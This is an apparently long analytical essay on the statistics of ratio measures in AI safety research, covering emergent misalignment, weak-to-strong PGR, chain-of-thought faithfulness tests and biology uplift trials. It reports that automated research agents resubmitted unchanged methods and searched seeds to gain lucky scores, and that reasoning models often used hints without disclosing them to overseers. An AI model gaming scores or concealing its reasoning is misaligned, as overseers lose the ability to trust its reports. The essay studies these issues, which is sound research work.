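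Papers differ in how they handle unbounded results. *Gas-surface scattering and collisional feedback in rarefied hypersonic flow* (2026), a physics paper, accepts whatever set the inequality produces. *Measured or Real?* (2026) applies a similar method to correlations corrected for unreliable measurement, and reports the full range from −1 to 1 when the inequality has no bounded solution. In its simulations, these intervals contained the true value at or above the nominal rate, but with very unreliable measurements their average width was about 1.9 out of a possible 2, which fairly reflects how little such data can show.

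Gleser and Hwang proved in 1987 that no valid method always gives a finite interval for a ratio whose denominator could be zero. *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?* (Hait, 2026) summarises their result as showing that any method whose intervals contain the true ratio at the stated rate must produce intervals with infinite average length.

Very different ratios can produce almost identical data. Suppose a fix reduces an effect by 3 points, and the standard error of the baseline effect is 1.4 points. The ratio of the reduction to the baseline is 30 if the true baseline effect is 0.1 points and 300 if it is 0.01 points, but no realistic experiment could tell those baselines apart. A method that covers both ratios 95 per cent of the time must therefore often produce intervals that reach 300, and an even smaller baseline would require longer intervals still. Any method that always gives intervals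 of limited length must miss the true ratio too often in some cases. This problem arises because the percentage of an effect removed has no bounds, unlike a quantity such as a correlation, whose interval cannot be longer than its scale.

### Two reporting rules

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses Fieller's condition to decide whether to report a ratio. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Before computing any ratio, Nadaf resamples the numerator and denominator together and checks the denominator's interval. If that interval includes zero, Nadaf reports no ratio and states that the reference is unusable. Otherwise, Nadaf reports the ratio, its interval and the denominator.

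One result that passes the rule concerns a group of internal directions in the model that represent a reckless persona. After ordinary training on bad examples, 27.7 per cent of answers were misaligned (interval 21.3 to 34.6). When Nadaf blocked these directions throughout training, none of 2,100 answers were. The denominator is clearly above zero, so the paper reports a reduction of 100 per cent. The bootstrap interval for that reduction runs from 100 to 100 per cent, because a count of zero always produces a zero-width interval. The rule doesn't prevent this, since it checks only the denominator.

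The rule would have excluded the 75 per cent figure in *Loyalty Capture* at the usual 95 per cent level, because the approximate interval for the baseline, −0.9 to 12.4 points, includes zero. At the 90 per cent level, the baseline would just have passed, even though the Fieller interval for the ratio reaches about 1,000 per cent. A baseline that passes therefore ensures only that the ratio has a finite interval, which may still be too wide to use.

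The rule also favours baselines that overestimate the effect by chance. If the true effect were 4 points with a standard error of 2, about half of all studies would pass, and those would overestimate the effect by about 1.5 points on average. If the effect after a fix is measured separately, the fix would then look more effective than it was. Studies can reduce this bias by testing on enough prompts for the baseline to pass easily.

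The rule also doesn't settle which denominator to use. Nadaf compared the first step of training on insecure code with the first step on the same code presented as teaching material, and measured how much more the insecure code pushed a model towards misaligned answers. The paper divides this difference by each of five reference quantities, all of which passed the check. The result was 0.027 with one reference and between −0.09 and −0.10 with the other four, so a researcher who chose the reference after seeing the results could choose the sign of the reported fraction.

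Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, guards against such a choice by defining the ratio before running any experiments. The ratio compares the effect of changing a test's settings with the effect of compressing a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. The numerator is the share of questions whose result changes between right and wrong when the setting changes, and the denominator is the average share that changes under ten compressed versions. The registered plan requires printing both inputs with the ratio, and treats the ratio as undefined if the denominator is zero.

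On a school mathematics test, switching between two built-in rules for finding the final answer in the model's output changed 45.5 per cent of the results, although the outputs were identical. Compression changed 28.7 per cent, so the ratio is 1.585. When both percentages are reported with the ratio, readers can see that both are large, so the ratio does not come from a tiny denominator.

Elsewhere in the paper, Singh uses a more fragile denominator, the net change in accuracy, which is the share of questions a model gains minus the share it loses. In one comparison of two compression methods, 17.7 per cent of the results differed but accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, a ratio of about 30. The interval for the accuracy gap runs from −2.24 to 1.34 points, so Nadaf's rule would have blocked that ratio. Singh reports both inputs, so readers can judge the ratio for themselves.

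Leaving out comparisons with zero net change can bias a summary of the ratio of changed answers to net change. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, and the net change was exactly zero in 145 of them. The median ratio among the rest was 3.85. Individual answers had changed in 128 of the 145, and counting those ratios as infinite raises the median to 4.20. Dividing the median share of changed answers by the median net change gives 5.40 and avoids dividing by zero, but it compares two typical values rather than measuring the typical ratio.

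### Performance gap recovered

Another ratio of differences comes from research on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, with the weak model standing in for a human supervisor. They summarised the results with a measure called performance gap recovered, or PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the definition as

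PGR = (trained model − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The strong ceiling is the performance of the same strong model after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means training on the supervisor's labels worked as well as training on correct ones.

Suppose that the weak supervisor scores 60 per cent, the trained model 63 and the ceiling 64. The PGR is 3/4, or 75 per cent. If each score has an independent standard error of one point, the gain of 3 and the gap of 4 each have a squared standard error of 2. They also share the error in the weak supervisor's score, so their covariance is 1. Fieller's inequality becomes

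8.32r² − 16.32r + 1.32 ≤ 0

and the 95 per cent interval runs from 8 to 188 per cent. The training may have recovered almost none of the gap, or may have produced a model well above the ceiling. This is despite a denominator that would pass Nadaf's check, since the interval for the gap is 1.2 to 6.8 points.

The delta method, a common shortcut, approximates the ratio with a straight line near the estimate and gives an interval of 13 to 137 per cent. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026) warns that this method understates the uncertainty unless the denominator is very precise. The table shows how much the interval can vary at the same PGR of 75 per cent.

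| Weak supervisor | Trained model | Strong ceiling | Standard error of each score | 95% Fieller set for the PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 80% | 1 point | 63% to 88% |
| 60% | 63% | 64% | 1 point | 8% to 188% |
| 60% | 63% | 64% | 1.5 points | everything except −321% to −200% |
| 60% | 61.5% | 62% | 1 point | every number |

A paired analysis could narrow these intervals if all three models answered the same questions. The third row is still a useful warning because a standard error of 1.5 points is typical of a test with about 1,000 questions.

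PGR can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trained image classifiers on data that differed from their weak supervisor's. In 11 of 19 tests with corrupted images, the strong model did worse than its supervisor, which makes the PGR negative if the ceiling is above the supervisor. If the measured ceiling is below the supervisor, a positive PGR means the strong model did worse than its supervisor. With a supervisor at 64 per cent, a strong model trained on its labels at 61 and a ceiling at 60, the PGR is again 75 per cent, although the strong model is 3 points below its supervisor.

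Anthropic used PGR in 2026 to test whether AI agents could do alignment research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways to train a strong model on weak labels. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work.

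Without the gap, these figures do not show how much accuracy improved. A rise of 0.74 in PGR is about 15 percentage points of accuracy if the gap is 20 points, but only about 3 if the gap is 4. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the team chose the two models partly because their performance gap was substantial. Choosing models this way protects against an unstable PGR because it makes the denominator large before the experiment begins.

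Even with a large gap, the agents could select lucky results, because they could submit as many predictions as they liked and see the PGR each time. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next generation. Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative than the score of 0.97. The best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where its score was twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, in Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4. The method improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise.

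A later paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used a more stable denominator. It had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It then measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the training closed. The perfect score is fixed, so only the original score adds error to the denominator, which is near zero only if the original model was already almost perfect. If the score rises from 60 to 63 out of 100, with the same standard errors of one point, the training has closed 7.5 per cent of the gap, with an interval from about 1 to 14 per cent. The drawback is that a perfect score may be unattainable, whereas PGR compares the model with a level that training has reached.

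Chen and colleagues point out that their best result is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and their errors independent, the winner would appear about 2.6 standard errors better than it was. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and the researchers excluded the attempts they caught. They also hid one benchmark for each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the original model on all ten hidden benchmarks, which lucky scores during the search cannot explain.

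## Correcting for chance when testing whether models disclose their reasoning

Small denominators can also cause problems when researchers correct a score for chance. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, published by Anthropic in April 2025) tested whether AI models disclose what influenced their answers. Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and overseers hope to spot misbehaviour by reading it. The researchers added hints to exam questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

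Some answers change by chance rather than because of the hint. To correct for this, the researchers divided the raw score by one minus a ratio of two rates. If the hint has little effect, that divisor is close to zero, and a raw score of 25 per cent can become 100 per cent.

### How the test works

The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a harder one. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, and looked for cases where the hint pointed to an option the model had not chosen without it. Some hints were right and others wrong. In one kind of hint, the prompt mentioned that a Stanford professor favoured the option. In another, false metadata contained the answer, and in a third, the prompt told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

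Among responses that switched to the hinted option, the raw score is the share whose chain of thought acknowledges using the hint.

Which model scores higher depends on the type of hint. For the class that includes unauthorised access, Claude scored 41 per cent and R1 19 per cent, although R1 scored higher overall. Anthropic's announcement does not give confidence intervals or the number of responses behind these scores, so readers cannot judge from it how reliable either ordering is.

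Anthropic also described several results in relative terms. Scores were lower on GPQA than on MMLU by 44 per cent for Claude and 32 per cent for R1. Training an earlier version of Claude on difficult mathematics and coding raised its scores by 63 per cent on one benchmark and 41 per cent on the other, before they levelled off at 28 per cent on MMLU and 20 per cent on GPQA. If the 63 per cent gain was on MMLU and the 41 per cent gain was on GPQA, and both were measured up to the plateaus, they amount to only about 11 and 6 percentage points.

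### The correction and its divisor

Let p be the rate at which answers switch to the hinted option, q the rate at which they switch to some other option, and n the number of options. Leaving out the original answer and the hinted one, n − 2 options remain for the switches counted in q. The correction assumes that chance switches land evenly, so each option attracts them at a rate of q/(n − 2), including the hinted one. Chance then explains a share q/((n − 2)p) of the switches to the hint, and the hint explains the rest:

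correction factor = 1 − q / ((n − 2)p)

corrected score = raw score / correction factor, capped at 1

The table applies this to a hypothetical test of 1,000 four-option questions, with q at 0.12 and a raw score of 0.25 throughout. The intervals come from Fieller's method, with the questions assumed to be independent and impossible negative values excluded.

| p | Switched to the hint | Of these, mentioned it | Expected by chance | Correction factor | Corrected score | 95% interval before capping |
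|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 120 | 30 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 25 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.38 to 1.26 |
| 0.08 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.49 upwards, no limit |

With 1,000 questions, sampling error could easily change p from 0.12 to 0.10, which would move the corrected score from 0.50 to 0.63. The raw score's interval is much narrower, at about 0.18 to 0.33 in the first row and 0.17 to 0.35 in the last.

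In the last row, 60 responses switched to the hint without mentioning it, exactly as many as chance would produce. If fewer had done so, the corrected score would exceed 1 and the cap would apply. For instance, the formula gives 3.25 when p is 0.065. When p is 0.06, the factor is zero and the score is undefined, and when p is lower, the score is negative.

Capping is reasonable for a single score, since a model can't disclose more than 100% of its uses of a hint, but it distorts averages more. Suppose five kinds of hint get corrected scores of 0.20, and a sixth, which barely affects the answers, is capped at 1. The average is 0.33, and half of it comes from the hint that provides the least information. Pooling the counts before dividing would avoid this. If each of the five effective hints had caused 240 switches per 1,000 questions, and the weak one 20, as in the last row, the pooled score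 would be 0.21.

The cap also makes an interval look more precise than it is. If an analyst bootstrapped the last row, nearly half of the resamples would give a score above 1, which the cap would reduce to 1. The interval would then run from about 0.49 to 1, hiding the fact that the data do not establish an upper limit. The average of the capped resamples would fall below 1, because the cap lowers the overestimates without raising the underestimates. About 3 per cent of the resamples would have a negative factor, and the analyst would need to state a rule for handling them. Reporting the score before capping is also useful because a value far above 1 is a sign that the hint barely worked or that the assumption about chance is wrong.

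### Why correct at all

Without a correction, the model in the last row would appear to conceal three-quarters of its hint use, although it may have disclosed every real case. Raw scores can also understate a model's openness on difficult tests. A model will probably change its answers by chance more often when it is unsure of them, which lowers its raw score on GPQA relative to MMLU even if it is equally open on both.

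With strong hints, the correction matters little. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that models changed their answers about 1 to 5 per cent of the time because of randomness or small changes in the prompt. Chua and Evans therefore chose hints that made reasoning models switch about 10 to 30 per cent of the time, and did not correct the scores. If the random changes were spread evenly over three other options, chance would account for at most 1.7 percentage points of a 10 per cent switching rate. Correcting for this would raise a raw score of 0.25 to at most 0.30.

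This problem affects one of Anthropic's own experiments even less. The researchers trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers matching a hint, until the models followed the hint more than 99 per cent of the time. The models almost never gave other answers, so the correction factor would be about 0.99 or higher. In most of these settings, the models still mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. Chance cannot explain that result, so it is better evidence of non-disclosure than the averages of 25 and 39 per cent, though only for models trained to exploit hints.

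### When chance favours the hinted answer

The assumption that chance switches are spread evenly across the other options is weakest when the hint is correct. In those cases the model must have answered wrongly without the hint, and a capable model that tries again is more likely to pick the right answer than another wrong one. Suppose that on a second try it switches to the right answer 6 per cent of the time and to each of the two remaining options 2 per cent of the time. If p is 0.12 and the raw score is 0.25, the formula gives 0.30, but the true figure is 0.50. The correction is too small, so the corrected score understates how often the model discloses its use of the hint.

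METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised this kind of objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), warning that Anthropic's correction may not account for guessing in all cases. To remove the need for the correction, its researchers replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only those that the model got wrong ten times out of ten. Ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 per cent, so they do not prove that the model cannot solve a problem, but they are much stronger evidence than the single failure in the original design.

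*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, takes the opposite approach, using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint and then adding hints that point to wrong answers. A model is unlikely to give a particular wrong answer by chance, so nearly every switch to that answer is due to the hint. However, the test covers only misleading hints.

Evaluators can also fix multiple-choice tests by choosing the hinted option at random from all the options the model did not pick. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, but random selection makes the hinted option as tempting as the rest on average, so q/(n − 2) is a fair estimate of chance. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) chose hints this way in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* but did not apply the correction.

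### Scoring only the responses that switched

The score depends on which responses it includes, and models differ greatly in how often they switch. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions each, with six kinds of hint pointing to wrong answers. The average switching rate ranged from 20.2 to 44.6 per cent. Young reported uncorrected disclosure scores assigned by a grader model. The last column of the table multiplies the switching rate by the share of switches without disclosure. This product is approximate because the switching rates cover six kinds of hint and the disclosure scores cover five.

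| Model | Switched to the hint | Disclosed it, when switched | Switched without disclosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.6% | 68.3% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 74.8% | 10% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22.4% | 39.7% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.2% | 73.1% | 5% |

R1 and MiniMax have almost the same disclosure score, but R1 silently followed hints about twice as often. Seed has the lowest score of the 12 models, yet it silently followed hints no more often than Qwen, which followed more hints of every kind. An overseer who wants to know how often the chain of thought will omit a decisive influence needs the last column.

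Selection also affects overall averages. The models Young tested disclosed 79.4 per cent of 3,232 switches caused by hints from unauthorised access, but only 35.5 per cent of 650 caused by a false claim that the model had chosen the option before. Pooling all 10,276 switches gives 69.7 per cent, while weighting the five kinds of hint equally gives 63.3 per cent. The pooled figure is higher because the hints that models disclosed most readily were also among those they followed most often.

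If a model rarely uses clues, the few responses left to score may be unusual. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85 per cent of the time, and suggested that using a clue and concealing it might go together, since developers disapprove of both. In that case the score would reflect the model's worst behaviour. METR restricted its analysis to clues that the Claude models used at least 95 per cent of the time, but reached that rate only with a rather unnatural prompt, which may itself have made the models mention the clues more often. Anthropic also encountered low clue use when testing Claude Opus 4. The correction is least stable when clue use is low, because a low p brings the factor close to zero.

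### Reporting the rates separately

The simplest alternative is to publish p, q and the raw score, with the number of responses behind each. Readers can then apply the correction themselves and see whether its divisor is near zero. It is also possible to correct for chance by subtraction alone:

undisclosed hint use = p × (1 − raw score) − q/(n − 2)

For the three rows of the worked example, this gives 3.0, 1.5 and 0 per cent of all questions, each with a margin of about 2 points. The margin barely changes as p falls, whereas the interval for the corrected score loses its upper limit. The result still assumes that chance switches are evenly distributed. A low figure may mean only that the model seldom follows hints, so it should appear next to p.

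Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models with cues about the user's preferences, such as political views, given either in the user's message or through a tool. They report how often answers follow the cue, how often those answers come with a stated decision to tailor them, and how often, out of all cued responses, the answer follows the cue without such a statement. This last rate was higher on every model when the cue came through a tool. The confidence intervals come from resampling whole scenarios, so they account for similarity among prompts from the same scenario.

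Reporting all three rates revealed one misleading improvement. A prompt asking models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between user messages and tools on seven models. For the Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because they silently followed cues in user messages more often, not because they silently followed cues from tools less often.

Gema and colleagues correct for chance by excluding cases where the model already took a firm position without the cue. Each scenario appears with cues for both of two opposing sides, so a model that ignored the cue and picked a side at random would match it half the time. The measured rates ranged from 43 to 58 per cent across conditions. Unless many answers took neither side, some of the silent cue-following could still be coincidence.

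### What counts as disclosure

Correcting for chance does not determine what the grader should accept as a disclosure. Young scored R1 at 74.8 per cent, nearly double Anthropic's 39. The correction cannot explain the gap, because it can only raise a score and Young did not use it. Young suggests that the reasons may be more explicit hints, possible updates to R1 and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of grader also affects the score. On the same responses, a second method that combined keyword rules with a panel of three models gave 82.6 per cent overall instead of 69.7, and 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9 for hints citing a professor.

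Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting a hint doesn't make a chain of thought unfaithful, because it compresses a complicated computation and can still reflect much of the real reasoning. They sampled 128 responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For one small model and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90 per cent at 16 responses. They take the increase with k as a sign that many explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

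But the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of attempts, just as attack success does. If every question had the same mention rate, a rate of only 13 per cent per response would give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one mention in 16 responses. An overseer usually sees one response, so the single-response rate is more relevant to oversight. The measure also drops questions on which fewer than 32 of the 128 responses switched to the hint, which adds a further selection effect.

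METR makes a stronger case that the score understates how useful the chain of thought is. Anthropic's hints were so simple that a model could get the answer from them without writing any reasoning. METR tested more complicated clues and also accepted responses that showed every major step in working out the clue, even if they never mentioned using it. In 21,272 responses where the model needed written reasoning to decipher the clue, METR found only three that plausibly failed this looser test. A separate detector model, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, identified 99.3 per cent of the clue-using responses and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the others.

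## How many times better novices do with AI help: biology uplift trials

Uplift trials measure how much access to a model changes human performance compared with existing tools such as internet search (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*). AI developers use them to judge whether a model could help people with little training make a biological weapon. A trial may have only ten participants in each group, whereas a tester can put thousands of prompts to a model. The result is often a multiple, calculated as the average score or success rate of the people with the model divided by that of a control group without it. This is a rate ratio, and a higher figure is more worrying.

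Few developers had run such trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with running one.

### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Average scores were 25% ± 13% for the control group, 63% ± 13% with Opus 4, and 42% ± 11% with the less capable Sonnet 4. Anthropic gives the uplift as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4.

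Anthropic's account of the trial does not explain what "± 13%" means. It could be a standard error, half the width of a 95 per cent confidence interval, or the standard deviation, which describes how far individual participants typically were from their group's average. The choice matters a great deal for the ratio. For two independent averages m₁ and m₂ with standard errors s₁ and s₂,

squared standard error of the log ratio ≈ (s₁/m₁)² + (s₂/m₂)²

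If the 13 points are a standard error, this is (13/25)² + (13/63)² = 0.270 + 0.043 = 0.313. The control group contributes 86 per cent of the total, because 13 points is a much larger share of 25 than of 63. The table compares the three readings, assuming nine people in each group.

| Meaning of "± 13%" | Implied standard deviation, in points | 95% interval for the multiple | 95% interval for the gain of 38 points |
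|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 39 | 0.8 to 7.5 | 2 to 74 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 20 | 1.4 to 4.4 | 20 to 56 |
| Standard deviation | 13 | 1.7 to 3.6 | 26 to 50 |

The first reading is hard to believe. It gives an interval for the multiple that includes both no benefit and a more than sevenfold benefit. (Fieller's method would put the lower limit just above 1 and set no upper limit.) Scores run from 0 to 100, so the standard deviation for nine people who average 25 can be at most about 46 points, and only if roughly a quarter of them score 100 and the rest score zero. A standard deviation of 39 would need a split almost as extreme, but every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, which makes a cluster of near-perfect scores unlikely. The other two readings are plausible, and on either of them Opus 4 clearly helped, though the size of the benefit is much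 less certain.

The multiple also depends on the rubric. Anthropic had already run the trial on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* gives the uplift as about 2.1 times. Under Deloitte's updated rubric, it was 1.53 times. Changing how many points the easy steps earn could by itself cause a drop this large. Suppose the control group scored 20 per cent and the assisted group 42, a multiple of 2.1. If a new rubric gave every plan another 21 points, the scores would be 41 and 63. The multiple would fall to 1.54, although the gain would still be 22 points.

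Unlike a success rate, which is zero when nobody succeeds, a rubric score has a zero point chosen by its designers, so it is doubtful that "2.53 times" describes anything beyond this rubric. If success meant producing a plan without critical failures, both groups would have had a success rate of zero and the ratio would be undefined.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, counted successes in a real laboratory for Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, while the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants attempted five tasks over eight weeks without human guidance, and staff assessed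 their samples without knowing which group each came from.

The preregistered primary outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) achieved this. The ratio is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, or about 14 and 31 completions, a multiple of 2.15. There were only nine completions, too few to test that multiple well. If AI did multiply the completion rate by 2.15, the AI group would still have four or fewer of the nine completions about 12 per cent of the time. With a true multiple of 1.4, this would happen about 29 per cent of the time.

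### How one trial gives both 0.79 and 1.42

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks together. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies in that range and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all.

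The 0.79 is the observed ratio for finishing the three core tasks, while the 1.42 is a statistical model's prediction for a hypothetical task. That difference explains only part of the gap, because the model's estimate for the three core tasks is also higher than the observed ratio, at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

The model assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, so it pulls estimates of poorly measured effects towards those of well-measured ones. The best-measured task was cell culture, which 68.8 per cent of the AI group and 55.3 per cent of the control group completed, a ratio of 1.25. The log-scale formula gives this ratio a squared standard error about one twenty-sixth of that for the primary outcome. In a simple weighted average, cell culture would count about 26 times as much as the primary outcome, and the nine completions of the full sequence would have little influence.

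The model also uses odds (successes divided by failures) instead of rates. In cell culture, the odds of success were 1.24 without AI and 2.21 with it, an odds ratio of 1.79. If AI also multiplied the odds of completing the core sequence by 1.79, the success rate would rise from 6.6 to 11.2 per cent, a ratio of 1.70. A modest ratio of success rates on an easy task can therefore imply a larger one on a hard task. This assumes that AI multiplies the odds by the same amount on both tasks, and nine completions are too few to test this.

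The pooled estimate is probably a better guess at the average effect than 0.79, which is based on so few people, but it is still weak evidence of a benefit. Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing the low completion rates, and five tasks give little information about how much the effect varies between tasks. The same limitation applies to their more reassuring conclusion that the typical effect is probably no greater than 2.6 times. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as a worst-case estimate.

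Two other results look stronger than they are. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but the same people attempted the steps in sequence, so the comparisons are not independent. In a model that uses only the furthest step each person reached, the estimated probability of a benefit is between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task. In cell culture, the one-sided p-value was 0.059 for all participants and 0.025 for the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The figure for all participants is safer, because the help people receive may affect whether they keep coming. Testing for an effect in either direction would roughly double both p-values.

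### How the control group limits the multiple

No success rate can exceed 100 per cent, so the control group sets a ceiling:

largest possible multiple = 100 / control group's rate in per cent

If half the control group succeeds, the multiple can be at most 2, even if everyone with AI succeeds. In cell culture, the control group's success rate of 55.3 per cent capped the multiple at 1.81, so no model could have doubled the success rate. The cap for the core sequence was 15, but only five people in the control group completed it.

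In an uplift trial, a harder task therefore leaves room for a larger multiple but produces fewer successes to measure it with. The table shows the interval a trial with 76 people per group would obtain if AI exactly doubled the success rate.

| Control group's success rate | Success rate with AI | Largest possible multiple | 95% interval around a multiple of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 20 | 0.6 to 6.6 |
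| 10% | 20% | 10 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| 20% | 40% | 5 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| 45% | 90% | 2.2 | 1.5 to 2.6 |

The last row has the narrowest interval, but a trial with that control rate could not distinguish a good model from a far better one. Hong and colleagues designed their trial for a control rate close to that in the third row, but the actual rate fell between those in the first and second rows.

An easy task can hide the effect of AI. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people that found no sign of uplift. The internet-only participants did surprisingly well on every task. Either the model did not help, or there was little room to improve on their results. Anthropic concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence either way.

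The control group's skill affects the ratio in the same way as the task's difficulty. Without AI help, trained biologists score higher than novices, which lowers the cap on the ratio. The term "novice" covers a wide range of people. Half of Active Site's participants came from biological fields. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of work done on computers, recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy for its written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds for its programming tasks. Because the ten people each answered many questions, their answers are clustered by person, and adding questions would do little to show how results vary between novices.

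The control group's tools matter just as much. Hong and colleagues blocked AI for their control group, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 still reported using it occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In Anthropic's planning trial, comparing the Opus 4 group with the Sonnet 4 group instead of the internet-only group would reduce the multiple from 2.5 to 1.5. The 2.5 measures the total help a model gives, and the 1.5 measures how much it adds to a model people could already use. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. This keeps the multiple from shrinking just because AI has become part of ordinary internet use, but it does not show how much a new release adds to current risk.

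The figures 2.53 and 1.42 come from studies with different outcomes, participants, models and control groups, so they don't show that AI help has a large effect on paper and a smaller one in the laboratory. Batalis (2026) argues more generally in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that an evaluation describes performance under specific conditions, and that broader claims need further evidence.

### Thresholds stated as multiples

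The limits of the multiple matter most when a developer uses it to decide on safeguards. For the planning trial, Anthropic judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. But the control group scored 25 per cent, so the multiple could not exceed 4, and reaching 5 would have required the Opus 4 group to score 125 per cent. The raw threshold could be reached if "raw uplift" means a score of 80 per cent, which is a multiple of 3.2, but not if it means a gain of 80 percentage points.

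The lower threshold of 2.8 corresponded to a score of 70 per cent. Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, which Anthropic considered too close to the threshold to rule out the need for stricter safeguards, so it released the model with them. The intervals support that decision, since all three include 2.8. Anthropic's decision to rule out the same need for Sonnet 4 is harder to justify from this trial alone. If the "±" figures are half-widths of 95 per cent intervals, Sonnet 4's multiple could be from 0.9 to 3.0. Anthropic also had other evidence, including tests by biosecurity experts.

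A ratio threshold such as 2.8 times can fail without anyone noticing. If the control group scores above 36 per cent, even a perfect score with AI help is less than 2.8 times as high, so every model passes. Better internet tools or more capable participants could raise the control group's score to that level.

Later in 2025, Anthropic set a lower threshold for a different trial, in which PhD-level experts wrote a laboratory protocol. Before testing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered two results that would count as an important signal: an uplift of more than 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 possible. The uplift was 1.97 times, with an average of 5.8 critical failures.

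The assisted group's average score of 0.668 implies about 0.339 for the control group, so an assisted average of 0.678 would have brought the multiple to the threshold of 2. The assisted group had only 10 members and the control group 11, so one assisted expert scoring about ten points higher would have been enough to reach it. Anthropic did not publish the spread of scores in its account of this trial, but with a standard deviation of 13 points in each group, the interval for the multiple would be roughly 1.5 to 2.5. The trial could not establish whether the model was above or below the threshold.

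The time limit also affected the multiple. Experts had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial but only two in an earlier trial of Opus 4. The control group in that earlier trial scored about 0.274, and against that score Opus 4.5's uplift would have been 2.4 times, enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic compared each model with its own trial's control group, which is fairer because both groups had the same time. But a developer that gives both groups more time may raise the control score and so lower the multiple, even if the model is just as useful.

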